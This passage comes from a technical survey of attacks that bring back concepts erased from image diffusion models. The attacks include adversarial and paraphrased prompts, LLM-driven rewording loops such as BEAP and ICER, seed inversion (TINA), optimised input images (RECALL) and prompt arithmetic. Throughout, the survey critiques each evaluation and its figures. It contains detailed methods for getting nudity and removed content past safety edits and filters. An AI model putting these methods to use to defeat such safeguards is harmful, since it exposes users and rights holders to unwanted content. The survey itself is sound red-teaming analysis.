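|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Flux | 44.0% | 40.4% | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| ESD, guidance 1 | 21.1% | 11.0% | 54.9% | 66.8% |
| ESD, guidance 3 | 14.7% | 18.3% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| EraseAnything | 29.4% | 29.4% | 53.2% | 51.5% |
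| MACE | 30.3% | 32.1% | 53.6% | 54.9% |

For nudity, Ring-A-Bell did slightly worse than the ordinary prompts even on the original Flux, so its low scores on the erased versions don't show that erasure works better on Flux. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the attack fails on Flux is too broad. In a test on ten everyday concepts such as cars and soccer, the version of the attack with three settings raised the rate on EraseAnything from 25.4% to 56.8%, though part of that gain may come from the extra tries.

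*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* reports Ring-A-Bell rates of 58.1% on the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 28.4% on the original Flux. Ordinary style prompts scored 62.1% and 31.8% on the same models. If the attack was aimed at styles, it did no better than ordinary prompts before erasure, so its lower rates after erasure are weak evidence that the erasure is robust.

Some evaluations reuse existing prompts instead of searching for new ones. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) tests flow-matching models, the family that includes Flux, with ready-made Ring-A-Bell prompts of 16, 38 and 77 tokens. Hsu and colleagues built these prompts with CLIP, so a low score may only mean that they don't carry over to a generator that encodes them with T5. Running the same prompts on the unedited generator would show whether they work there at all.

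## Finding readable paraphrases, synonyms and translations that work

Ring-A-Bell's strings of tokens depend on a particular text encoder, and nobody would write them by hand. But any text encoder that handles English can process a description in plain English, and anyone who can prompt the model can type one.

### Why a description can work when the name fails

When ESD or UCE is used to make a model forget Mario, the video-game plumber, the edit targets his encoded name. A prompt for a stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache and blue overalls gives the denoiser different vectors, and the edit changes the picture only to the extent that these resemble the vectors for his name.

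A concept also covers a region of embeddings. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embedding of "a photo of Church" in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier's top guess was a church for 86% of the pictures generated without added noise, 75% at a noise ratio of 0.3, and 38% at 0.5. An edit that targets a single embedding can therefore miss much of the region.

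Erasure spreads to related wording, but unevenly. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five phrases for the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models in 38 on average. Erasing the name and prompting with the phrases gave similar results. In *Receler* (2023), a model with airplanes erased also drew no airplane when the prompt said "jet", although this is only one illustrated example.

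Related words can also lead a model to depict a concept. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, asked the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris" and got both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe. A list of synonyms for "Eiffel Tower" would probably not include that phrase.

### Describing the concept without naming it

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues tested the Mario description by generating 200 pictures per model from prompts with his name and 200 from a description without it. A vision-language model then rated each picture's resemblance to Mario from 0 to 4, which they converted to a scale of 0 to 100. AP, AGE and ACE are newer methods that, like ESD, fine-tune the denoiser's output. The last column shows results for the researchers' proposed remedy, which erases Mario using several varied prompts instead of his name alone.

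| Erasure method | Simple prompts with his name | Description without his name | Same description, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.63 | 77.25 | 84.63 |
| ESD | 9.75 | 48.50 | 59.13 |
| AP | 6.13 | 38.13 | 33.75 |
| AGE | 7.38 | 15.38 | 9.38 |
| ACE | 0.00 | 1.38 | 5.25 |

These are resemblance scores, not success rates. UCE's 77.25 corresponds to about 3.1 out of 4, where 3 means the character appears to be Mario.

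The test has no score for the original model, and the description is detailed enough that a model never trained on images of Mario could still score some points by drawing a plumber in the right clothes. The description also mentions Nintendo and the Mushroom Kingdom, Mario's fictional home, so it relies on associated names as well as his appearance. Still, the ACE results show that an edit can resist this prompt without losing other characters. ACE scored 89.15 when asked for ten other characters, compared with 94.78 for UCE.

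The remedy worked better on prompts that named Mario than on the description that left out his name. It lowered ESD's score on simple prompts from 9.75 to 0.50 but raised its score on the description by more than ten points. ESD's extra training prompts put Mario in different situations, such as fighting, but they all included his name. The paper's main text reports results on the description only for AP, one of the two methods that improved on it.

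Fuchi and Takagi included a check on the original model. They had GPT-4o write prompts that hint at a concept without naming it, and selected ones that made the original model draw it. (They wrote the prompts for a few concepts by hand and took others from an existing benchmark.) They then tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts, with five pictures per prompt, using the score

$$M_2 = \lambda \cos\big(\mathrm{IE}(f(p)),\, \mathrm{IE}(f_C(p))\big)$$

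Here $p$ is the prompt, $f$ is the original model, $f_C$ is the model with concept $C$ erased, and $\mathrm{IE}$ is an image encoder. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if two separate checks both find the concept in the erased model's picture, and 1 otherwise. A high score means the concept is gone and the rest of the picture has changed little.

| Concepts | UCE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.579 | 0.302 | 0.659 |
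| Painting styles | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.415 |
| Characters and a logo | 0.640 | 0.460 | 0.617 |
| Celebrities | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.580 |

Styles scored lowest for all three methods. In one example, a model with Van Gogh's style erased by SPM still produced an image in his style when given the prompt "A painting of starry night." The object scores are harder to interpret, because many of the methods also failed to erase cats, dogs or frogs when the prompt named them. A low score can also mean that the edit changed the rest of the picture, so the table doesn't show how often a description brings the concept back.

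### Translated prompts

There is little evidence on whether translated prompts recover erased concepts, and too little to give a typical success rate. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tests this directly by using a language model to translate 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, then measuring the share of pictures that still contain the concept. All five languages use the Latin alphabet, and four of them are closely related, so the test covers a narrow range of languages.

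A fair test also has to check that the original model can draw what the word means in that language. *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) proposes ways to measure this, including checking whether the pictures for a word differ from those for other words in the same language, and comparing them with pictures for the English word.

*Lost in Translation?* (2024) measured whether correcting faulty translations of concept names improved the generated pictures. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, larger corrections brought no significantly larger improvement in some languages, which suggests that the model handles those languages poorly. Significant corrections improved the pictures from AltDiffusion, which has a multilingual text encoder, in every language tested. If a Japanese prompt for a church fails on an erased Stable Diffusion model, it may have failed on the original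 model too.

Translation is also more useful for some concepts than others. "Mario" and "Van Gogh" are the same in most languages that use the Latin alphabet, so a translated prompt still contains the erased name. But "church" becomes "iglesia" in Spanish and "Kirche" in German, which gives the text encoder a different token sequence.

### Automating the search with a language model

Writing descriptions by hand is slow. BEAP, the attack by Komaei Koma and colleagues, has a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, do the rewriting. The attacker knows which concept is missing and has an ordinary prompt for it, but can only send prompts to the erased model and look at the pictures. The search runs in rounds:

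1. The language model writes ten rewordings of the starting prompt.
2. The erased model draws a picture for each.
3. Three scoring models rate every picture for the presence of the concept, its match with the starting prompt, and its visual quality.
4. The program picks three of the rewordings, favouring those with the best match, and gives them to the language model with their scores. The language model uses this feedback to write ten more.

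The search stops when a picture passes all three thresholds, or after ten rounds and 100 pictures.

BEAP also gives the language model 20 common English words related to the concept. It finds them with a concept vector like Ring-A-Bell's, computed with a public copy of CLIP. Removing these words lowered the average success rate on nudity only slightly, from 97.8% to 94.6%.

The table gives the results for nudity on 200 prompts. The first three columns use the OpenNSFW2 detector, which is separate from the NudeNet detector that guides the search. The last two columns count only pictures that also match the starting prompt and look good enough.

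| Erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP | All criteria, UnlearnDiffAtk | All criteria, BEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 60% | 99% | 10% | 28% |
| ESD | 46% | 61% | 95% | 32% | 69% |
| MACE | 12% | 22% | 97% | 10% | 42% |
| SPM | 46% | 68% | 99% | 22% | 72% |
| Receler | 26% | 70% | 99% | 20% | 55% |
| Average | 27.2% | 56.2% | 97.8% | 18.8% | 53.2% |

BEAP did far better than UnlearnDiffAtk, even though UnlearnDiffAtk can use the model's weights. But the starting prompts produced nudity only 50% of the time in the original model, so BEAP must have both undone the edits and found prompts that elicit the concept more strongly. Running BEAP's prompts on the original model would help separate the two effects.

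Komaei Koma and colleagues report that BEAP needed an average of 32.1 pictures per prompt, counting each failed search as 100. The same calculation for the stricter measure gives about 87. The 32.1 figure can't come from the stopping rule above, because only 28% of prompts on UCE ever met all the criteria. Most searches should therefore have run for all ten rounds, yet the reported average for successful searches is 3.19 rounds. If OpenNSFW2 decided when those searches ended, every extra picture would have added to the chance of a false alarm.

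BEAP also works on objects. A model edited with Receler drew no golf balls from 50 prompts that asked for them, but BEAP recovered them in 92% of cases, or 66% by the stricter measure. UCE was a poor test for this object because it had barely reduced how often golf balls appeared.

### How much of the success comes from repeated tries

BEAP can generate up to 100 pictures for each prompt, whereas the rate without an attack comes from a single picture. Some searches would succeed just because they had more chances. If each picture independently has a probability $p$ of showing the concept, the chance of at least one success in $n$ pictures is

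$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At the 6% rate for UCE, the chance of recovering the concept at least once is 86% after 32 pictures and 99.8% after 100. These figures are upper limits because the 6% is an average over different prompts. If a few prompts nearly always work and the rest never do, retrying the same prompt with new seed noise adds almost nothing.

Komaei Koma and colleagues ran no baseline that resends the starting prompt with new seeds, and none that rewords it without feedback, so their results don't show which of these extremes is closer to the truth. They did vary the number of rewordings per round. On UCE, cutting it from ten to five lowered the success rate from 95% to 63%, so the number of tries matters. But raising it to fifteen also lowered the success rate, to 77%, which they attribute to redundant rewordings.

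The golf ball result for Receler is better evidence that rewording helps, because its starting rate was zero. But that rate came from 50 pictures, too few to rule out a 1% chance per picture. At 1%, 100 tries would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffZOO*, come closer to the missing control. Their attack replaces words in a prompt with substitutes suggested by a language model, BERT. It keeps a probability of replacement for each word and a set of weights over 20 substitutes. To improve these numbers without the model's weights, it nudges each one up and down and compares the detector's loss:

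$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(z+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(z-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

Here $z$ is one of the numbers, $\delta$ is the size of the nudge and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is low when the detector finds the concept. DiffZOO averages many such estimates. The baseline, DiffZOO-Lite, tests the same number of candidate prompts but makes substitutions at random.

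| Average over six protected models | No attack | Random substitutions | Guided substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.33% | 49.83% | 58.33% |
| Violence | 5.67% | 80.13% | 93.33% |

For nudity, random substitutions account for 28.5 of the 37 points gained. The guided search took 40.3 hours on average, and the random search took 2.2. In small tests on two online services, random substitutions beat guided ones in three of four comparisons.

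One reason may be that the nudges are tiny, around 0.00001. They hardly affect which words the program picks, so the estimates may be mostly noise. The random baseline still changes the wording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of new seed noise. But it shows that many unguided tries can achieve most of what a guided search does.

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ICER, an attack that also uses a language model to reword prompts but learns from earlier successes on other prompts. ICER stores pairs of original and reworded prompts and shows the language model three of them as examples. It chooses the three by Thompson sampling. For each pair, it keeps a probability distribution based on how often that pair has helped, then draws a random number from each distribution and uses the pairs with the highest draws. This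 favours examples that have worked while still trying others.

Chin, Chen and colleagues tested ICER only on prompts that had failed on all six protected models, and they required the new picture to resemble the one from the original prompt. They tried up to 30 rewordings of each prompt and generated three pictures for each rewording that met the resemblance requirement. ICER succeeded on 48.71% of the nudity prompts against ESD, 36.27% against Receler and 17.60% against AdvUnlearn. These rates are much lower than BEAP's, but the prompts were harder and the resemblance requirement was an extra condition for success.

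One of ICER's comparisons makes the benefit of remembering past successes look larger than it is. On ESD, ICER's 48.71% is compared with 15.24% for three fixed, handwritten examples. But 15.24% is also the reported rate for a single pass with five rewordings per prompt. With the same five rewordings, adding memory raised the rate to 24.25%. Much of the remaining increase came with further tries.

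ICER was also effective on other concepts. On ESD models, it recovered Van Gogh's style in 58% of cases and churches in 52.78%.

### Whether a filter would notice the prompts

Readable attacks are much harder to catch with a filter for strange text. A gibberish detector flagged every Ring-A-Bell prompt, 51% of the original I2P prompts and 26% of BEAP prompts. BEAP's average perplexity was 569, close to I2P's 505. A filter strict enough to stop most BEAP prompts would therefore block many requests from real users.

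Chin, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different perplexity measure, calculated over short stretches of text. Its values cannot be compared with BEAP's.

| Prompts | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| ICER | 820 |
| Original I2P | 3,030 |
| P4D-K | 10,580 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 10,840 |
| P4D-N | 38,050 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 69,880 |

Because P4D-K and UnlearnDiffAtk keep the original prompt, they score lower than P4D-N and Ring-A-Bell. ICER's prompts are more predictable than real users' prompts, which often consist of loosely connected phrases.

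Readable prompts may not evade every filter. Komaei Koma and colleagues write that BEAP's prompts are "undetectable to safety filters", but they turned Stable Diffusion's filters off and tested the prompts only for gibberish and perplexity. A filter that checks a prompt's meaning could detect a description of Mario, and an image filter doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. When Dang and colleagues added an image safety checker to an ESD model, DiffZOO's success rate on nudity fell from 52% to 38%.

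## Starting from images, noise and latents instead of text

Learned words, adversarial tokens and plain descriptions all reach the denoiser through the prompt, but the denoiser also takes a noisy latent as input. Anyone running the model can choose the starting latent. Image-editing programs routinely start from a latent made from a photograph, which the model then redraws.

Erasure methods mostly do not target this route. ESD and UCE set targets for particular text inputs, but not for an empty prompt combined with a latent that already contains a half-formed church. Developers also have good reason not to change the empty-prompt prediction much, because the guidance formula uses it at every step of every image. Fine-tuning can still change this prediction as a side effect, so testing is needed to find out how much of the concept can still be recovered this way.

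A latent made from a photograph of a church already contains a church, so the model may return what it received, a problem that text attacks mostly avoid. The success rates below therefore mean little unless the reader knows what the user had to control and how much of the concept was already in the input.

### Tracing a picture back to its seed noise

Most of these attacks rely on DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a deterministic sampler. A noisy latent is a mixture of a clean latent and noise:

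$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_t$ comes from a fixed schedule. It is close to 1 when the latent is almost clean and close to 0 when it is almost pure noise. At each step, DDIM first uses the denoiser's prediction to estimate the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

It then mixes the same predicted noise back in at the next, lower level:

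$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$$

Because the sampler adds no fresh randomness, DDIM inversion can run the process in the other direction, from a picture to a seed that regenerates it. Solving the two equations for $z_t$ gives

$$z_t = A_t\,z_{t-1} + B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$$

$$A_t = \sqrt{\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}}, \qquad B_t = \sqrt{1-a_t} - \sqrt{\frac{a_t(1-a_{t-1})}{a_{t-1}}}$$

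The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides of the equation because it is an input to the denoiser. Standard inversion avoids this problem by using the prediction for the known latent, $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},c,t-1)$.

A one-number latent illustrates the error in standard inversion. Let $A_t = 0.9$ and $B_t = 0.5$, and let the denoiser always predict 0.4 times its input. Starting from $z_{t-1} = 1$, standard inversion gives $0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.1$, while the exact answer is 1.125. Sampling one step back from 1.1 gives 0.978 instead of 1. If the same relative error occurred at each of 50 steps, sampling would recover only about a third of the original value.

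### Seeds for pictures that the model should have lost

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used inversion to look for seeds that still produce erased concepts. They reasoned that a model with churches fully erased should have no seed that is both plausible as random noise and able to produce a good picture of a church. They therefore measured how plausible each seed was as noise and how good a picture it produced.

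The first is reconstruction quality. They inverted a picture, generated an image from the resulting seed, and compared it with the original by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which rises as the pixel differences shrink. They treated 25 decibels or more as high quality.

The second is the likelihood of the seed. Ordinary seeds come from a standard normal distribution, so the negative log-likelihood of a seed with $d$ numbers is

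$$\mathrm{NLL}(z_T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, $d$ is 16,384, and random seeds score close to 23,200. A lower value isn't necessarily better. A seed made entirely of zeros has the highest likelihood of all and produces a poor picture, since the model never trained on anything like it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how far a set of inverted seeds was from ordinary ones, relative to the seeds of unrelated photographs:

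$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

$E$ holds the seeds for pictures of the erased concept, $R$ holds the seeds for photographs from the COCO dataset, and $\mathcal N$ holds ordinary random seeds. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the values in one set would have to shift to match the other. A score near 1 means the seeds for pictures of the erased concept are about as plausible as those for ordinary photographs. Successful erasure should raise the score well above 1.

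They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, though not in every combination, and found seeds that gave high-quality reconstructions in every case. The highest relative distance was 2.49, for ESD with parachutes erased, and many edited models scored about the same as the original. Reconstructions of Van Gogh paintings and churches were less exact than those of parachutes, probably because brushstrokes and bricks have more fine detail to match.

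The likelihood measure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends only on the length of the seed vector. A seed can have an ordinary length and still contain a pattern that random noise would almost never produce. The score is also relative, and in the one distribution that Rusanovsky and colleagues plot in detail, from a model with nudity erased, the seeds for COCO photographs differed from random seeds too. A score of 1 can therefore mean that both sets of seeds are unusual.

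#### One picture, many seeds

Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several seeds that lead to the same picture. They took an unrelated photograph, found a latent for it, and adjusted that latent over 3,000 steps so that the decoder turned it into the target picture. Inverting the adjusted latent gave a seed, and starting from another photograph gave another seed. They found at least ten seeds for each of five pictures per concept. Reconstruction was somewhat worse than with a single unconstrained seed.

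On ESD models, the average cosine distance between these seeds was 0.58 for a Van Gogh picture and 0.69 for a tench. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that fully erasing a concept may be intractable, because a developer would have to deal with a vast number of seeds. But two independent random seeds of this size would have a cosine distance of about 1, so the seeds they found have a good deal in common, perhaps because each encodes the same picture.

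The method requires the erased model's weights, control over the seed and a copy of the target picture. An attacker gains nothing, because the output only reproduces the picture they started with, and Rusanovsky and colleagues present the work as an analysis rather than an attack. Inversion could even reproduce a scrambled picture of a church, though poorly.

### Inversion with an empty prompt

Rusanovsky and colleagues supplied each picture's caption during inversion. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an empty prompt instead, to test whether a model can still draw a concept without text. The two predictions in the guidance formula are then the same, so guidance has no effect and the sampler follows the plain DDIM equations.

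Xiang and colleagues tried standard inversion with the erased concept's name and with an empty prompt, and both failed. When they used the name, the edit counteracted it and inversion did not recover the image. With an empty prompt, inversion recovered the layout but not the details, so a Van Gogh painting lost its brushwork. They explain that without text the denoiser's predictions are less constrained, and the small error at each step carries into the next.

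TINA corrects the error before moving on:

1. Encode the target picture as a clean latent $z_0$.
2. Make the standard estimate of the next latent, $z_t$, with an empty prompt.
3. Adjust $z_t$ by gradient descent, 25 times, to reduce the loss below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all 50 timesteps. The last latent is the seed.
5. Run the same erased model from that seed, again with an empty prompt.

The loss measures how far $z_t$ is from satisfying the exact inversion equation:

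$$\mathcal{L}_t(z_t) = \lVert A_t\,z_{t-1} + B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - z_t\rVert_2^2$$

A latent that makes this zero is a fixed point, meaning that putting it into the right-hand side of the inversion equation returns the same latent. In the toy example, the standard estimate of 1.1 leaves a gap of 0.02 between the two sides, and the gap is zero at 1.125.

On an ESD model with tench erased, standard inversion with text succeeded in 30% of cases, TINA with too few adjustments in 46%, and full TINA in 70%. Xiang and colleagues didn't test a text prompt with the full set of adjustments, so the comparison doesn't show how much TINA's empty prompt contributed. Rusanovsky and colleagues got good reconstructions with captions using Renoise, an inversion method that also refines each step, which suggests the refinement matters a lot.

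#### Results against attack-trained erasures

TINA's advantage over other attacks was largest against erasure methods that include attacks in their design. The table gives attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Erasure method and concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | TINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE, nudity | 63.4% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| RECE, Van Gogh | 64% | 40% | 74% |
| AdvUnlearn, nudity | 23.2% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
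| AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh | 2% | 44% | 70% |
| STEREO, nudity | 25.4% | 16.9% | 81.0% |
| STEREO, Van Gogh | 0% | 4% | 44% |
| STEREO, tench | 2% | 2% | 72% |

Concept inversion's style scores are low partly because its learned word often produced portraits of Van Gogh instead of pictures in his style. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style more often than TINA did from both Ablating Concepts (77% vs. 74%) and SPM (88% vs. 80%).

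TINA's rates vary little between erasure methods. For tench, they range from 68% to 78% across five methods, and for Van Gogh, from 70% to 80% on all except STEREO. This suggests that the rate depends largely on how accurately the inversion reproduces the target and how often the classifier recognises the target. Xiang and colleagues don't report the classifier's rate on the target pictures themselves, which would give the upper limit for TINA's rate.

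The STEREO style result is therefore the most informative. In the failed cases, the composition came back but the brushwork and colours did not, even though the seed came from a picture that had them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style, and that a style is easier to disrupt than an object because it is spread across the whole picture.

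They also tried TINA on PixArt, which uses a transformer as its denoiser. They used ESD to erase parachutes from the model, and they show examples of recovered parachutes but don't report a success rate.

To argue that the concept comes from the model, they compared the optimised seeds for four objects with the activations those seeds caused inside ESD models. In a two-dimensional plot, the activations grouped by object but the seeds did not. This shows that the denoiser responds differently to the four sets of seeds, but the seeds could still contain picture information, because such a plot can easily miss a pattern spread over 16,384 numbers.

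TINA needs the same access as the previous method: the erased model's weights, control over the seed and an image of the concept, in this case one from the original model. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that unconstrained inversion could rebuild a target even in a randomly initialised network, so TINA's successor, *TINA+*, adds a penalty for latents with far less energy than the diffusion process would give them.

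### Latents from the original model

An attacker who lacks the erased model's weights can invert a picture with the original model and start the erased model from the resulting seed. Weng and colleagues' benchmark includes latent tests, which use seeds from DDIM inversion, as well as tests with text prompts and learned words. The learned-word and latent tests each have a white-box version, which prepares the input on the erased model, and a black-box version, which prepares it on the original model.

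In the black-box version, learned words recovered the object far less often than words learned on the erased models themselves, succeeding in 41.2% of cases on ESD, 35.7% on UCE and 12.4% on Receler. Adding slight random noise to the reference pictures before learning the words raised these rates to 74.0%, 54.2% and 15.1%. Weng and colleagues think the noise shifts the learned word's meaning and makes it harder to suppress.

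Latents carried over better. The table shows how often a detector found the erased object, averaged over ten everyday classes.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name, random seed | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Black-box latent, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Black-box latent, prompt "image" | 40.7% | 58.9% | 44.8% |
| Black-box latent, object's name | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
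| White-box latent, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

In the black-box tests, the erased object was less likely to appear when the prompt named it than when the prompt was empty, because the name activates the edit, which an empty prompt largely avoids.

UCE's 95.2% is close to the original model's 96.1% on the named prompts that produced the reference pictures. If UCE's narrow edit leaves the empty-prompt prediction almost unchanged, a seed from the original model will lead to nearly the same picture. The close match between UCE's black-box and white-box rates supports this explanation. ESD's lower black-box rate suggests that its fine-tuning changed the empty-prompt prediction more.

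Seeds from a slightly different generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, also worked, with success rates of 89.9% on ESD, 78.1% on UCE and 90.5% on Receler. Weng and colleagues write that these rates are consistently higher than with a matching original model, but the rate for UCE was lower.

The "black-box" attack still requires a good deal of access. The attacker needs the weights of the original model or a closely related one, and the erased model has to accept a starting latent, which a website with only a text box does not allow. The attacker also needs a picture of the object, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information".

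Their proposed defence, IRECE, uses cross-attention early in denoising to find the parts of the latent that match the erased concept's name, and replaces them with fresh noise. In the white-box test with an empty prompt, this cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% on ESD, from 94.9% to 54.5% on UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% on Receler. Nothing else in the input indicated the concept, so these drops fit the view that the latent had been carrying much of it. Like other sampling-time defences, IRECE can protect an online service, but anyone with the weights can switch it off.

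### Optimising a picture to go with the prompt

Many versions of Stable Diffusion accept a picture together with a prompt. They encode the picture, add noise, and denoise the result, guided by the prompt. The RECALL attack, introduced in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses this feature. It leaves the prompt unchanged and searches for a picture that makes the prompt produce the erased concept again.

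The search needs one reference picture of the concept, which can come from anywhere. It starts from a blend of 25% reference and 75% random noise, and encodes both the blend and the reference as latents. At each of 50 timesteps it adds the same noise to the two latents, runs the erased model on both with the original prompt, and compares the predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{ref},t}, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{adv},t}, c, t)\rVert_2^2$$

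Here $z_{\text{ref},t}$ comes from the reference and $z_{\text{adv},t}$ from the picture under construction. The program makes 20 small updates to the second latent per timestep and stops as soon as the concept appears. It then decodes the latent into a picture and submits that picture with the prompt. (The published update rule adds the gradient step, although reducing the loss would require subtracting it, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check the sign.)

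Reproducing the reference is the simplest way to bring this loss to zero. The program also mixes 5% of the reference latent into the other latent at every fifth timestep. Over a full run, these ten mixes alone would close about 40% of the gap between the two, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. The final picture can therefore contain much more of the reference than the initial 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods and included baselines that show what an unoptimised picture contributes. The table gives average success rates.

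| Input | Nudity (I2P) | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 24.3% | 59.6% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Reference picture only | 9.0% | 0% | 15.2% | 83.2% |
| Prompt and reference picture | 27.7% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 69.2% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.9% | 97.2% | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| RECALL | 80.8% | 97.4% | 73.4% | 97.0% |

The parachute results are weak evidence about what the erased models can draw. Submitting the reference picture without a prompt already gave a parachute 83.2% of the time, so most of RECALL's success could come from the model keeping the parachute already in the picture. Churches are a better test, because the reference alone gave a church in only 15.2% of cases, and adding the prompt raised this to 34.6%. RECALL doubled that rate, although its results ranged from 20% to 100% across the ten methods.

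The reference image alone never recovered the Van Gogh style, so RECALL must do more than copy that image into the output. But the text prompts alone recovered the style in 59.6% of cases, partly because Liu and colleagues counted it as recovered whenever it was among the classifier's top ten predictions. UnlearnDiffAtk, which changes the text, did as well as RECALL.

The choice of reference image mattered little. With three other church pictures from the internet, the success rate was 92% to 96% on ESD and 66% to 72% on UCE. The outputs varied in composition, so RECALL doesn't simply copy its reference. Some of its advantage over the baselines may come from the stopping rule, though, because RECALL checks for the concept repeatedly during the search, while the baselines get one try per picture.

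RECALL took about 65 seconds per successful attack, compared with roughly 140 to 230 for UnlearnDiffAtk. It requires the erased model's weights for the search and an image input for the final step.

### Rebuilding a concept from several noise predictions

*Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (Petsiuk and Saenko, 2024) recovers erased concepts through composition, a feature that lets the user combine several prompts in one generation and give some of them a negative weight. The attack needs no picture, optimisation or access to the model's weights. Let $g(c)$ be the push that a single prompt $c$ gives the image, which is the bracketed difference in the guidance formula multiplied by the guidance scale $\alpha$.

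To compose prompts, the sampler starts from the unconditional prediction and adds or subtracts one such push for each prompt. These pushes often combine like vectors, so the push for "sports car" is close to the sum of the pushes for "car" and "fast".

Petsiuk and Saenko describe erasure as blending the original push $g^*(c)$ with a replacement $y_0$:

$$g(c) = \lambda(c)\,y_0 + (1-\lambda(c))\,g^*(c)$$

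The number $\lambda(c)$ says how strongly the edit affects prompt $c$. They assume that it is close to 1 at the erased concept $c_t$ and decays exponentially with distance from it. An attacker can then pick an unrelated detour concept $c_d$, ask for the two concepts together, and subtract the detour. As the detour moves further away, $\lambda$ falls towards zero for both prompts, and

$$g(c_t + c_d) - g(c_d) \;\to\; g^*(c_t)$$

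Their example erases zebras and uses cakes as the detour. Suppose that each push has two numbers, one for zebras and one for cakes, and that the edit replaces "zebra" with "horse", whose push is (1, 0):

| Prompt | Original push | $\lambda$ | Push after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zebra" | (4, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| "a cake in the shape of zebra" | (4, 3) | 0.25 | (3.25, 2.25) |
| "a cake" | (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 3) |

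Asking for a zebra directly now gives only the horse's push. Subtracting the third row from the second gives (3.25, −0.75), which is most of the original push towards zebras and a slight push away from cakes. The attacker adds this difference to an ordinary prompt such as "zebra standing in the field".

The proof holds only under exponential decay and vector-like addition. In practice, a zebra-shaped cake is only a limited distance from a zebra, so some of the edit's effect remains. Adding more detours strengthens the attack, and Petsiuk and Saenko also tried combining cakes, written text and songs.

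A variant uses the concept that replaced the erased one. If the edit replaced "zebra" with "horse", the attacker adds "zebra" and subtracts "horse". This amplifies any remaining difference between the two, so it fails if the edit has made them identical. It also works badly when the replacement is a broader category that includes the target, because subtracting "robot" also pushes the image away from R2-D2. Petsiuk and Saenko therefore recommend that developers use broad replacements.

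They tested Ablating Concepts, ESD-u and UCE on everyday objects, zebras and two fictional characters, with 20 prompts per concept and five seeds per prompt. They counted the pictures whose CLIP similarity to the concept's name passed thresholds set by the original model's scores. The attacks raised this count on all three methods, and many times over on ESD-u and UCE. The attacks helped less when Ablating Concepts had run for 200 training steps instead of 100. CLIP similarity is a loose criterion, and a striped cake might pass a low threshold for "zebra", but the gains also appeared at the high thresholds, where the concept should be clearer.

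The user only has to control how the prompts combine. According to Petsiuk and Saenko, some online services, including Midjourney, offered this feature, so the attack can work without access to the model's weights. The input contains the word "zebra" but no picture of one, so the model has to supply the zebra's appearance. A service could block the attack by refusing any component prompt that names the concept. The attacker would then have to look for prompts that describe the concept without naming it.

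## Reusing an attack on other erased models

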